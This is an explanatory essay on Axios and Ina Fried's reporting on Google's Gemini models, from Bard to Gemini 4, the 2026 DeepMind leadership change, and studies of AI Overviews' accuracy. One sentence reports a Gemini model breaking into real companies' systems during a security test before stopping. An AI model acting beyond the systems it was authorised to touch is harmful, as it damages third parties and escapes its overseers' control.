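# Ina Fried's coverage of Google's Gemini models and AI product launches

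## Ina Fried, Axios and Google's place in the AI race

Ina Fried is the chief technology correspondent of Axios, a US news company that specialises in short articles and email newsletters. She also co-writes AI+, its weekday newsletter on artificial intelligence. She covers Google, among other companies. Google's AI models and chatbot are both called Gemini, and they compete with OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

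Fried had reported on technology companies for more than sixteen years before she joined Axios. According to the World Economic Forum's profile *Ina Turpen Fried*, she wrote for the Orange County Business Journal and the Orange County Register, covered computer chips for Bridge News, and then spent a decade at the news site CNET, covering companies including Microsoft and Apple. Roush (2017), in *Axios Media hires Ina Fried as chief tech correspondent*, reports that she started at CNET in May 2000 and moved in 2010 to All Things Digital, a technology site that later became Recode. She covered mobile technology there and rose to senior editor. When Axios hired her in January 2017, she described the job as explaining to general readers how technology stories matter and said this "doesn't mean dumbing it down."

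Fried's first newsletter at Axios was Login, which began on 13 March 2017 with an interview with Bill Gates. During those years she also interviewed Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for "Axios on HBO", as SXSW's *Ina Fried* records. Login became AI+ on 17 July 2023, with Ryan Heath as her co-writer. In Login's last issue, sent on 14 July (Axios, 2023), she reviewed its past coverage. Gates's comments on AI and his warning about pandemics had held up, but his enthusiasm for virtual and augmented reality had not, nor had the promises made for 5G, on which Login had "spilled a lot of ink". She added that writing about technology means tempering enthusiasm with "an awareness of its pitfalls". Few reporters publicly review their old launch coverage, and hers is a useful caution for anyone who reads product news on the day it appears.

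By 2026 Fried had new colleagues on the newsletter. *AI safety gaps* (2026), the 31 August issue, names her and Madison Mills at the top, and Axios' *Sign up for free newsletters* lists Maria Curi as a third writer.

### ChatGPT and the threat to Google's search business

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text to produce language by predicting it. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by March 2023, according to ETCentric's *Google Takes Its Bard Search Bot Public, a Rival to ChatGPT* (2023).

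Chatbots threatened the way Google makes money. Google sells ads among its search results, and advertisers usually pay when somebody clicks. A chatbot gives a finished answer, so its user has less reason to look through links, paid or unpaid. People might take their questions to ChatGPT instead of Google, but Google could also lose revenue by copying ChatGPT, because its own AI answers could replace the clicks it sells. In May 2025, Axios (2025) reported that it was unclear whether and how Google would earn the advertising revenue from AI answers that it earns from traditional search.

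Google's first reply was Bard, a chatbot it announced in February 2023 and opened to some users in the US and UK that March. Axios' *Google begins public testing of Bard chatbot* (2023) called it Google's "ChatGPT rival" and noted that it ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, an existing Google language model. Liedtke's *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot* (2023) described Google as scrambling to catch up with Microsoft, which had just put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine. Also in 2023, Google merged its DeepMind and Google Brain research groups into Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini.

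Google has used the name Gemini for its family of models since December 2023, and in February 2024 it renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini too. In *Your AI guide*, written for Axios readers, Pandey, VandeHei and Allen (2026) describe ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as consumer products through which people use each company's language model. Google's shared name causes some confusion because a headline about "Gemini" may refer to either the product or the model.

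Google also brought the models into search through two other products, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that appear above the links, and Google made them the default for many US searches in May 2024. AI Mode is a separate, chat-like version of Google Search, which the company said in May 2025 it would open broadly in the US. Both can hallucinate, meaning they can present false statements as fact. Axios' *Google's AI summaries cause headaches and spawn memes* (2024) pointed out that this matters more in search than in a chatbot because many people use Google to check what chatbots tell them.

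Google's standing in the AI race was again in doubt by the summer of 2026. In July, Axios reported that poor morale at Google DeepMind had helped to delay a flagship model. 凤凰网科技's *谷歌旗舰大模型难产背后* (2026), a Chinese summary of that story, cites an employee who had worked on training models. The employee traced the trouble to Google's rush to defend search against ChatGPT, during which it gave no priority to coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming work in several steps with little supervision). Google denied that morale was holding back its models, and one unnamed employee's account is weak evidence for why a company of that size fell behind.

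The reorganisation that followed is better documented. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported in August that Google was gathering its AI leadership at its headquarters in Mountain View, California, after delays and departures. Demis Hassabis, who had run Google DeepMind from London as chief executive, became its chairman, with a strategic role. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over responsibility for getting results quickly. Google had pledged to spend as much as $205 billion that year to support its AI plans.

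Several Axios reporters cover Google's AI, so a story is Fried's only if it carries her byline. Sam Sabin, who also writes Axios's cybersecurity newsletter, explained in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (2026) how a Gemini model had entered real companies' systems during a security test. Mills (2026), in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, covered the model that Google hoped would close the gap with OpenAI and Anthropic. In Fried and Mills's newsletter, the names at the top of an issue do not show who wrote each item. The issue of 2 October 2026, *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026), opens with a long story by Curi. In the issue of 31 August, Fried wrote the lead item, on chatbots and suicide risk, Mills wrote the second, on a start-up's funding, and Adriel Bettelheim wrote the third.

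### How an Axios story works

Axios calls its house style "smart brevity". Its stories consist of short paragraphs and bullet points, and many of the paragraphs open with a stock phrase in bold. Axios calls these phrases "Axioms" and uses about a dozen. Axios HQ's *Axioms cut read time and boost comprehension* explains several of them. "Why it matters" gives the context readers need to see how the news affects them, "Yes, but" introduces a qualification or counterpoint, and "Between the lines" introduces insight and analysis. "The other side" is not on that list, but Axios reporters use it often, and its meaning depends on whose view the story has presented so far. It introduces Google's defence in the 2024 story on AI Overviews, which is mostly criticism of the company, and the case against Google in a story based on an interview with one of its executives.

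Fried's *Google's general counsel says AI can't replace human judgment* (8 September 2026) is a story of about 770 words based on an interview with Halimah DeLaine Prado, Google's top lawyer.

Fried opens with the company's position, giving DeLaine Prado's view that AI can help lawyers but should not replace them. Under "Why it matters" she adds her own context: Google is entering a crowded market, where Thomson Reuters and start-ups such as Harvey already sell AI tools to lawyers. Under "Driving the news" she introduces Gemini Enterprise for Legal, which Google had released the month before, and lists the tasks it can help with, from briefs to checking citations. She gives no source for that list and mentions no test of it. Under "Between the lines" she offers a small piece of analysis, picking out "help" as the key word. The three bullets beneath it return to DeLaine Prado.

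Fried raises the objection after some 280 words, under "The other side": lawyers have filed briefs citing cases that an AI model made up. Her examples are a Georgia prosecutor, whom the state's supreme court suspended from practising before it for six months, and two lawyers whom a federal appeals court sanctioned. She also cites the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, who has counted more than 2,000 cases involving such errors. This is strong evidence about lawyers' use of AI in general but no evidence about Google's product, since Fried does not say which tools the lawyers used. She then raises worries about hourly billing and about how junior lawyers will learn their trade, and includes DeLaine Prado's responses to both.

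Fried saves her own judgment for the last lines, under "What we're watching", where she calls DeLaine Prado's hopes a "bet" and says it is an open question whether the profession can keep enough human training and accountability for it to succeed. Axios has no opinion section. It has promised its audience never to have one and to write every item to "inform, analyze and explain" (Axios, 2021). A reporter's verdict therefore has to appear within a news story, and readers have to distinguish it from the reporting.

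The labels are only a rough guide to that. In Fried's item on chatbots and suicide risk, "Between the lines" introduces a finding from the study she is reporting rather than her own interpretation. "Yes, but" can introduce a point for or against a model. Mills uses it for a report that some Google employees found Gemini 4 disappointing, which the company disputed. Sabin uses it to say that the model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real.

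A passage's position in the story matters more than its label, because many readers do not get far. Granger (2022) reports Axios's own finding that readers spend an average of 26 seconds on an article, and describes how the company designs the first screen on a phone to hold a headline, a picture and two labelled paragraphs. Each issue of AI+ gives its reading time. The 31 August issue was 1,110 words, "a 4-minute read", which is roughly 280 words a minute. At that speed, a reader covers about 120 words in 26 seconds. In the general counsel story, that is enough to read the interviewee's main claim and the description of Google's new product, but the reader stops at "Between the lines". The false citations come another half-minute later, and Fried's closing doubt comes near the end of the third minute. Reading times vary widely around the average, and subscribers to a specialist newsletter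 may be more patient than most. Still, the order favours Google in a story built on an interview with a Google executive, because the company's account comes first.

### What short stories leave out

Axios stories on Google vary in length. The one on Bard's public test in 2023 has about 230 words, less than a third as many as the general counsel story. Even in a longer story, a reporter who has to fit in the news, its context and an objection must leave out most of the detail readers would need to judge the claims. Fried calls her interview with DeLaine Prado "wide-ranging" but prints only a dozen or so remarks from it, without the questions. She also leaves out the price of Gemini Enterprise for Legal, its error rate, and how it compares with the rival products she names.

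Axios has worked this way from the start. Nieman Lab (2018) noted that it published its interview with President-elect Donald Trump as several separate posts, the longest of them 643 words, rather than as an hour of video or a 3,000-word transcript. Lyz Lenz argued in the Columbia Journalism Review in 2018 that the style flattens nuance, and complained that the links offering more depth mostly led to other Axios pages. She was writing about a series of longer themed newsletters, and her criticism only partly fits Fried's story. Four of the story's eight links go to Axios stories, including the one behind Charlotin's count, so a reader who wants the count itself has to go through an earlier article. The other four, from which a reader can check a good deal, go to Google's product page, a Bloomberg Law report on the appeals court, the American Bar Association's guidance on billing and a law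 school's AI policy.

Axios would answer that a longer story is no use to people who never finish it. Its editor-in-chief, Sara Kehaulani Goo, made this point about 2,000-word stories to Granger's publication, and Press Gazette quotes the company's aim of reaching "an executive reader" and people in power in Washington. These readers may need to know quickly that Google has entered a market, but brief coverage is less useful to them if they have to decide whether the product works.

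How much the missing detail matters depends on the evidence behind a story, and coverage of Google's AI draws on three kinds. Much of it starts from company announcements, many of them made at Google I/O, the company's developer conference each May. The reporter usually has Google's description and chosen test results, but little time to try the product. Mills's story on Gemini 4, for example, repeats Google's claim to lead on certain benchmarks, or standard tests, without naming them or giving scores. Other stories start from failures in products already in use, such as the false answers in AI Overviews. Readers can see those failures for themselves, but they can't tell from screenshots how often the product goes wrong. The rest come from interviews in which Google's leaders discuss safety, responsibility and the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI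 that matches or surpasses people across most mental tasks. Interviews are much better evidence of what executives were willing to say on the record than of what the company then did.

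## Reports on launches, from Bard to Google I/O 2026

Readers can return to launch stories a year or two later to see which promises Google kept. Fried's role in these stories is only partly clear. She contributed to an Axios item on Gemini's debut in December 2023, photographed Pichai on stage at Google I/O in 2025, and signed a note in the AI+ issue that led with the leadership change of August 2026. The rest of the coverage is best attributed to Axios in general.

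### Bard and the question of haste

Pichai announced Bard in a blog post on 6 February 2023. Semafor reported in *Google announces its new AI bot, a ChatGPT rival named Bard* (2023) that Google gave it to a few early testers and promised a public release "in the coming weeks". On 21 March, Google opened a waitlist for the public test. Axios reported that Bard often offered three drafts of an answer and had a "Google it" button for people who also wanted ordinary search results. It said companies across the industry were hurrying because they wanted to look like leaders and needed feedback from users to improve their products. Axios warned twice that chatbots make up facts, and added that they repeat stereotypes found in their training data. Google gave similar warnings. Axios's warnings were about chatbots in general, and its coverage did not include a test of Bard.

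Google previewed Bard in February in a blog post by Pichai, the day before Microsoft's event for its new Bing, but the Axios story wrongly said that Google had done so at an event. Axios may have confused the post with Google's public demonstration of Bard, which Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* places after the post. Bard's first answer in the demonstration, about the James Webb Space Telescope, was false, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value. Axios also left out the telescope error, the obvious example of the fault it was warning about.

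The slip bears on whether Google rushed, because a company usually plans an event for weeks but can publish a blog post in a day. Danny Goodwin, Search Engine Land's editorial director, recalls that Microsoft sent his colleague an invitation on 2 February for a briefing on the 7th. Google then suddenly had its own news for reporters, and published it less than 24 hours before Microsoft's event. Elizabeth Reid, the Google vice president in charge of search, later testified in the US government's antitrust case that Google had not rushed Bard out because of Microsoft. She said that Microsoft's announcement had contained errors too, and that Google had hesitated because the technology was new and made mistakes.

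Her answer explains the errors but not the date. Goodwin's sequence of dates makes it likely that Google's managers hurried the announcement, though he is openly scornful of the company and timing can't prove intent. Semafor noted, however, that Google had been working on conversational models for years.

### Gemini's debut and the end of the Bard name

Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. Ultra was for the hardest tasks, Pro was for a wide range of tasks, and Nano could run on a phone, as Axios reported in *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023). The models could take in video, images, text and speech, but at first they replied only in text or code. Bard switched to a version of Pro the same day. Google held Ultra back for more safety testing and promised it to developers and businesses "early next year".

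Axios presented the launch as an attempt to keep up. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had all improved their products in the previous few weeks, and Google was "under pressure" to give details of its own. The item Fried helped write, which Axios (2023) published the same day, contains almost the same sentence. It ran the Gemini news alongside a report that Elon Musk's start-up X.ai had apparently raised at least $134.7 million.

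Google's claim to have caught up depended on test scores. Albergotti reported in *Google takes on OpenAI with release of Gemini model* (2023) that, according to Google, Gemini led every other model on 30 of 32 standard benchmarks, most of which OpenAI's GPT-4 had previously led. Axios added Google's statement that Gemini was the first model it knew of to beat human experts on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning in 57 subjects, and cited a technical paper in which Ultra outscored GPT-4. But Bard users had Pro, not Ultra. Axios reported both facts far apart in the story without connecting them, so a reader could easily have concluded that the chatbot available that afternoon was better than GPT-4.

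Google also showed reporters a video in which Gemini seemed to recognise drawings and objects and comment on them without text prompts. In one example, it looked at two colours of yarn and suggested things to knit. Axios usefully noted that this example used Ultra and most of the others used Pro, but did not explain how Google had made the video. Days later, Fortune (2023) cited a Bloomberg report that Google had given the model still frames from the footage and typed its prompts. Axios had described the video accurately, but the video misrepresented how people would have to use the model.

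Google kept its promise about Ultra on 8 February 2024, when it put the model on sale in a paid version of its chatbot, which it renamed Gemini the same day. In Google's announcement, *Bard becomes Gemini*, Hsiao (2024) explained that the new name reflected the models behind the product. The change happened on a Thursday, as Liedtke (2024) reported in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini*, but Axios' *Google Bard is called Gemini now and expands to mobile, paid versions* (2024) dated it to a Tuesday.

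The subscription cost $20 a month and included two terabytes of online storage, which Google hoped would make it look better value than ChatGPT Plus or Microsoft's Copilot Pro. Axios was more sceptical about the free product. Google was promoting Gemini as the successor to Google Assistant, but Gemini could not yet open a user's calendar or play music from Spotify, and Google had no version for speakers or televisions. This was the most practical doubt in these launch stories, since anyone with an Android phone could check it before switching.

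### Google I/O in 2024 and 2025

Google made so many announcements at I/O in May 2024 that Axios' *Live*, a story updated during the keynote, mostly lists them. The list includes Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model; Veo, a video generator; and the US launch of AI Overviews. Hassabis presented Project Astra, a planned assistant that could watch through a phone's camera and talk without delay. In the demonstration, it told a user where she had left her glasses.

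Much of the rest concerned the context window, the amount of material a model can consider at once. It is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text, often parts of words. Google already let developers use a million tokens, which Axios equated to hundreds of pages of text or an hour of video. Google said it would double the limit for some developers. Pichai also talked about agents, imagining one that would change a person's address on many websites after they moved to a new city.

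Axios compared Google's announcements mainly with OpenAI's. They came a day after OpenAI announced its GPT-4o model and a week before Microsoft's developer conference. OpenAI had also said that users would be able to interrupt ChatGPT while it was speaking, and Google promised the same for Gemini. Axios likened Google's "Gems", which are customisable chatbots, to OpenAI's custom GPTs. The only real objection in the story was publishers' fear of losing traffic. Axios called the glasses demonstration "impressive" and did not ask how Google had produced it, although the trouble over the Gemini video was only five months old.

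A year later, the main novelty was the price of AI Ultra, a $250-a-month subscription that Google introduced alongside its basic $20 plan for people who wanted the most access to its newest tools. Axios' *Google is putting more AI in more places*, published that week in May 2025, also covered a film-making tool called Flow, a coding agent called Jules and prototype glasses that could translate speech. Axios saw Google's task as improving its main products with AI without harming search and advertising. Microsoft had opened its own conference the day before, and Anthropic was to hold its first that Thursday.

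Axios published this story on its website and, on 21 May, in its AI+ newsletter. Only the newsletter version includes an objection, in a "Yes, but" passage about publishers' traffic and Google's advertising revenue. Both versions cover Deep Think, a mode in which the model tries several approaches to a problem and judges which is the most promising. The website version says that Google will add it to Gemini 2.5 Pro, but doesn't mention that only trusted testers would get it at first. The newsletter does, and explains that Google wanted to do more safety testing.

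### Google I/O 2026 and the token count

By May 2026, Axios was describing different competition for Google. Microsoft, Google's chief rival in the Bard stories, does not appear in *Google unveils broad new push to put AI everywhere*. Axios wrote that Google had perhaps the deepest resources of any company in AI, but also the most to defend against newer apps built around the technology. The next morning, AI+ went further and called chatbots an "existential threat" to search.

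Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, which it said was much faster than the best models and performed nearly as well. It said a more powerful Pro version was "coming soon". Gemini Omni was supposed to turn any medium into any other, but at first it made only video. An agent called Spark would handle recurring tasks. Google also cut its top subscription from $250 to $200 a month, added a $100 tier, and redesigned the search box to expand for longer questions.

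Axios used a remark by Pichai himself as its "Yes, but". He had told reporters that people now wanted "real value" from the products they use every day, and that Google had been concentrating on this. The remark wasn't much of a test for Google, because its chief executive both raised the doubt and answered it in the same sentence.

Pichai also said Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, up from 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. Axios called tokens "a key measure of AI usage." By these figures, the monthly total grew about 49-fold in the first year (480 ÷ 9.7) and about 6.7-fold in the second (3,200 ÷ 480), or roughly 330-fold over both. The growth rate therefore fell a great deal, although the monthly total rose by 2,720 trillion tokens in the second year, compared with 470 trillion in the first.

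These figures show that Google's models were doing far more work, but not how many people wanted it done. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a New York Times article published the same week, gives Google's count of 900 million regular users of the Gemini chatbot, more than double the number a year before. Tokens had grown about three times as fast. If all 3.2 quadrillion came from those users, each would account for about 3.6 million tokens a month, or around 90,000 English words a day, the length of a novel. Hardly anybody talks to a chatbot that much, so most of the total must come from elsewhere, such as AI summaries in search and software that other companies build on Gemini.

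Product changes can also raise the token count without adding users. An hour of video takes as many tokens as hundreds of pages of text. Reasoning models work through a problem before they answer, which uses tokens that the user may never see. An agent that watches for concert dates uses tokens day and night.

The token count also doesn't measure usefulness, since a false answer uses as many tokens as a true one of the same length. A better model can even lower the count. Google advertised that Gemini 3.6 Flash, released that July, used up to 17% fewer output tokens than its predecessor, according to Axios' *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models* (2026). A job that had taken 1,000 tokens might then take 830, which would benefit the customer but reduce Pichai's total.

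Gemini did much worse on another measure of use. Axios noted in *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) that in July no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies. OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market, and many of Google's customers buy from Google directly. But its users can switch models easily, so their choices give some evidence of preference that a company-wide total does not.

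### The Gemini 3.5 Pro that never came

Axios gave one line to the Pro model promised at I/O, though it was the most important item in the announcement for anyone comparing Google with OpenAI and Anthropic. Google had gone further than "coming soon" and said "next month", according to Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, a Fortune article based on interviews with three current DeepMind employees and one former one. Google missed the June date and then a second one in mid-July. eWeek's *Google Gemini 3.5 Pro Misses June Launch Target* summarises a Bloomberg report that Google had spent extra time on the model's coding and had refreshed its training data in late June, with disappointing results. Bloomberg also blamed the number of teams that had to coordinate their work.

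On 21 July Google released three smaller models instead. Axios mentioned the missing model under "Yes, but", along with Google's reply that it was still in testing. Axios wrote that the race had moved from "benchmark bragging rights" to the best model at the lowest price, and that Google was sensibly building a range of models for different jobs. This analysis had some merit, because companies were worried about the cost of AI, but it was also the most favourable way to describe a week in which Google had only cheaper models to offer. Axios quoted a DeepMind employee saying "We're behind" in its story on morale two days later.

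That story drew on half a dozen current and former employees, one of whom said Google had neglected coding agents. Nolan's reporting strengthens that claim. All three DeepMind engineers she interviewed attributed the delays to coding, although some of them may also have spoken to Axios. A Google spokesperson acknowledged to her that the company needed to improve at coding and agents. Micah Hill-Smith, whose firm Artificial Analysis tests models independently, told her Google was well behind on benchmarks for coding agents.

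The part about morale is harder to judge. Employees described burnout and anger over a Pentagon contract. Google answered that a smaller share of its AI staff had left in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, and that over 90% of people offered an AI job there accepted. Neither figure accounts for seniority, and Google had just lost Noam Shazeer, a leader of Gemini, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

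Fortune (2026) reported that in early September Google's website still listed Gemini 3.5 Pro as "coming soon", the phrase Axios had used in May, and that Google had discarded some internal versions of the model. By then Google's best available model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked tenth on Artificial Analysis's overall index. When Google announced Gemini 4 on 30 September, initially for a small group of partners, Mills wrote in Axios that the model expected in June "never came out". Google reported strong coding scores for Gemini 4. But Nolan, writing in Oreskovic's newsletter *Google's journey back to the AI frontier* (2026), reported that employees had told Bloomberg the model struggled with some coding tasks, and that two insiders saw signs Google had tuned it to do well on tests. Google disputed that it was weak at coding.

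### The change of leadership in August 2026

The delay was still unresolved on 5 August, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, left the same day after 27 years at Google. He and three senior colleagues were starting a company called Discovery Loop, which Google was investing in and supplying with computing.

Google announced the news under a cheerful title, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026), and introduced it as "some changes" that Pichai had shared with staff. Hassabis wrote that he was handing over daily operations to have time for "the big picture". In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Axios described a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said Google was trying to put a positive spin on the departures. But it quoted at length from memos by Hassabis,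 Pichai and Kavukcuoglu, and quoted no critics from outside the company.

A second story, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, called the change the biggest upheaval among AI executives since OpenAI briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023. It quoted X posts by three outsiders, two of whom had worked at Google, including a former engineer there who wrote "it's so over". One of the three had since deleted his post. A better-informed, unnamed source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more involved than Hassabis in recent model releases. The story led AI+ on 6 August. Fried signed a note in that issue joking about her old university's plan to teach AI, which shows that she worked on the issue but not that she wrote the lead story.

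Google said that the two departures were unconnected and did not link either to the late model. Dean's explanation gives this some support, as he told the New York Times that he wanted the freedom to make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest. The reason for Hassabis's departure is less clear. Pichai wrote in his memo that Google had to "accelerate", and one engineer told Nolan that Google generally reorganises when something performs badly. It is reasonable to suspect that the delay played a part, but nobody who made the decision has said so publicly.

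Google kept two of its three promises about release dates. Bard came within "the coming weeks", though only for people on a waitlist, and Ultra arrived early in the new year, but Gemini 3.5 Pro did not come at all. Nothing in the launch stories would have helped a reader tell that the third promise would turn out differently. On the day of an announcement, a reporter can establish what Google is selling, at what price and to whom, and which rival it has in mind. The reporter needs another story some months later to establish whether the rest arrived and whether it works as well as it did in the demonstration. Axios published more than one such follow-up about Gemini 3.5 Pro.

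## Reports on errors in AI Overviews and other released products

Within days of the US launch of AI Overviews in May 2024, people were posting screenshots of wrong answers. Axios published its main story about these errors on 24 May. The story also led that morning's AI+ newsletter, whose writer uses the first person and thanks two colleagues for editing. This makes Fried a likely author but doesn't prove it, so it is safer to credit Axios.

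Axios wrote of "scores of glaring errors" and described several. One overview gave dangerous advice about rattlesnake bites, and another recommended glue to keep cheese on a pizza. Others got the number of US presidents wrong, repeated the conspiracy theory that Barack Obama is Muslim, or presented articles from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, as fact. One was written as if Google's AI had children, and gave their favourite recipe. Axios didn't quote the snakebite answer, the most serious item on the list, but Quartz reported that the advice was to "cut the wound or attempt to suck out the venom."

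Margaret Mitchell, a former AI ethics researcher at Google, made the story's most important criticism. She wrote that the examples were not "gotchas" and that people should point out "clearly foreseeable harms" before, for instance, a child died. Her argument holds even if errors are rare, because a search engine that answers enough medical questions will eventually give a wrong answer to somebody who acts on it. Axios included her comment on its website but cut it from the newsletter.

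In September 2026, Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*, reported FBI allegations that an Oregon man and a partner had taken $1.3 million from dozens of women, aided by manipulated overviews that falsely identified him as an NFL player. Axios had warned in 2024 that overviews could pick up and promote bad material from the web, though its warning concerned AI-generated text rather than fraud.

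### How a summary of real pages can be wrong

AI Overviews draw on web pages as well as what a model learned in training. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) explains that Google's systems first assess whether a summary would help with a search. They find relevant pages using the same ranking systems as ordinary results, and a customised Gemini model then writes a summary with links to supporting pages. Google concludes that overviews generally don't "hallucinate" as other AI products might, but it uses the word only for statements that a model makes up. A summary that repeats a joke from a web page as fact would not count as a hallucination, even though it gives the reader a false answer.

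Some errors come from the choice of source pages. One overview recommended eating at least one rock a day. Almost nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat, and little serious writing existed on the question, which Google calls a "data void". One of the few pages on the subject was a satirical article republished on a geological software company's website, and the overview summarized it accurately. The advice to use glue came from a joke on Reddit.

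In other cases the page was accurate and the model misread it. The false claim about Obama apparently came from a page on an Oxford University Press research platform, according to DailyAI's *Google AI Overview*. DailyAI also found overviews that copied text from blogs without removing the bloggers' references to their children, which probably explains the family recipe in Axios's list. Proof News' *Lessons From Google's AI Mistakes* described a fault in which an overview accurately restates the answer to a different question. Readers are unlikely to notice this because the answer doesn't look absurd.

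Engadget's *Google is currently struggling to define words like disregard, stop and ignore* (2026) reported that in May 2026, people who looked up "disregard", "stop" or "ignore" got an odd AI Overview instead of the usual definition. Google said its overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries". The model had presumably treated the words as instructions.

### Google's explanation

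Google told Axios that the examples came from "generally very uncommon queries" and did not represent most people's experience. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* agreed that a question about cooking spaghetti with gasoline was uncommon, but argued that questions about presidents' religion and cheese sliding off pizza were ordinary searches that Google had handled well until it added AI.

Google gave a fuller account in a blog post on 30 May, blaming misread queries, misread language on web pages and a shortage of good information on some subjects. It confirmed the glue and rock answers, but said that a very large number of the screenshots were fake and that overviews giving dangerous answers about dogs in hot cars, smoking in pregnancy and depression had never appeared. Quartz had reported as genuine an overview about depression that suggested jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. Axios's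 list included nothing on those three subjects.

Google said it had made more than a dozen technical changes. Its systems would better detect nonsensical questions and rely less on satire and potentially misleading forum posts. It said it had also restricted overviews for searches where they weren't helpful and tightened the rules for health searches. These changes limit when an overview appears or which pages it draws on. To address cases where the model misreads a reliable page, Google mentioned only unspecified improvements to its algorithms and the removal of answers that broke its rules.

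Google also reported finding a content policy violation on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an overview. Violations included content that was potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against its rules. The figure leaves out most ordinary mistakes, such as the wrong year for a battle, because they don't break those rules. It also leaves out any violations that Google missed. Because Google counted unique queries, a bad answer to a popular question would apparently count once, however many people saw it.

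### Measurements of accuracy

The Decoder's *Google admits flaws in its "AI overviews"* argued in 2024 that only a thorough investigation by neutral parties could prove or disprove Google's claims. The best-known attempt came two years later, when the New York Times commissioned the AI start-up Oumi to test the overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 generated the answers, and repeated the test in February 2026, after Google switched to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%.

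The questions came from SimpleQA, a set that OpenAI created to test language models on facts. Oumi's software searched Google for each one, captured the overview and collected the passages it cited. An OpenAI model then judged whether the overview contained the right answer, and one of Oumi's models, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited passages supported every claim in the overview.

The overviews did much worse on support than on accuracy. With Gemini 3, only 39% were both correct and fully supported. Gemini 3 was correct more often than Gemini 2, but The Decoder reported that 56% of its correct answers could not be verified from the linked sources, up from 37% with Gemini 2.

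Google said the study had "serious holes". A spokesperson told Ortiz, in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, that the study used one AI to grade another, on an old benchmark that was full of errors and didn't reflect what people really search for. Oumi had people check a sample of the grading, which partly answers the objection to AI grading, but the one sample it describes had only 25 overviews. Google preferred a corrected version of the benchmark, SimpleQA, with about a quarter of the questions. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about three percentage points of each other, so using the corrected one would probably not change the result much.

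The third objection is stronger. OpenAI accepted a question for SimpleQA only if GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 had answered it incorrectly. Ordinary searches, such as those for a shop's opening hours, are not selected this way, so the test may well exaggerate how often people get a wrong answer. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point was "somewhat valid", but that outside tests were still essential. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology noted that Google had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures.

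Google's figure of one in 7 million and Oumi's figure of 9% wrong don't conflict, because they measure different things. Google counted rule-breaking answers to its users' searches, while Oumi counted wrong answers to difficult test questions. An overview that names the wrong winner of a prize would count as an error in Oumi's test but not in Google's figure. Google also published its figure nearly two years before Oumi's second round.

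Oumi's 9% error rate doesn't give a reliable count of wrong answers. Search Engine Land repeated an estimate of tens of millions an hour, based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year. That is about 570 million searches an hour, and 9% of them is about 51 million. But the estimate assumes every search produces an overview. If about a fifth do, the total falls to around 10 million, and even that assumes everyday searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions.

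In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis used more realistic searches. From 13 March to 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the US. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them, but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to break the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. People checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

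The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For most of these (7.0% of all claims), no cited page mentioned the claim. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the sources disagreed with one another about 1.4%. Health had the highest share of supported claims among the 19 subject areas, at almost 95%. The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%, because the researchers couldn't read cited posts and videos on social media. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The researchers also wrongly counted some weather forecasts as unsupported, because the cited pages had changed by the time they were saved.

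Oumi found that a third of claims lacked support, three times as many as Xu and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from Oumi's harder questions. Oumi also compared claims only with the passages that Google had linked to, whereas Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Neither measure of support shows whether a claim is true. An unsupported claim may be correct, and the advice to eat rocks would have counted as supported because the cited page contained it.

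### What viral examples can show

A genuine screenshot proves that a product gave a particular answer at least once, which is enough to show that the company's safeguards can fail. Several similar cases may show why. The rock and glue answers together suggested that AI Overviews had difficulty with jokes, which Google then confirmed.

Nobody can calculate an error rate from screenshots, however many people post, because that requires a known number of answers chosen without regard to whether they are right. People share the funniest answers and ignore the good ones, and some try to provoke mistakes or forge them, so viral examples probably make absurd answers look more common than they are. They probably also make plausible errors look rarer, because hardly anybody posts a screenshot of a slightly wrong date or a link that fails to support a claim.

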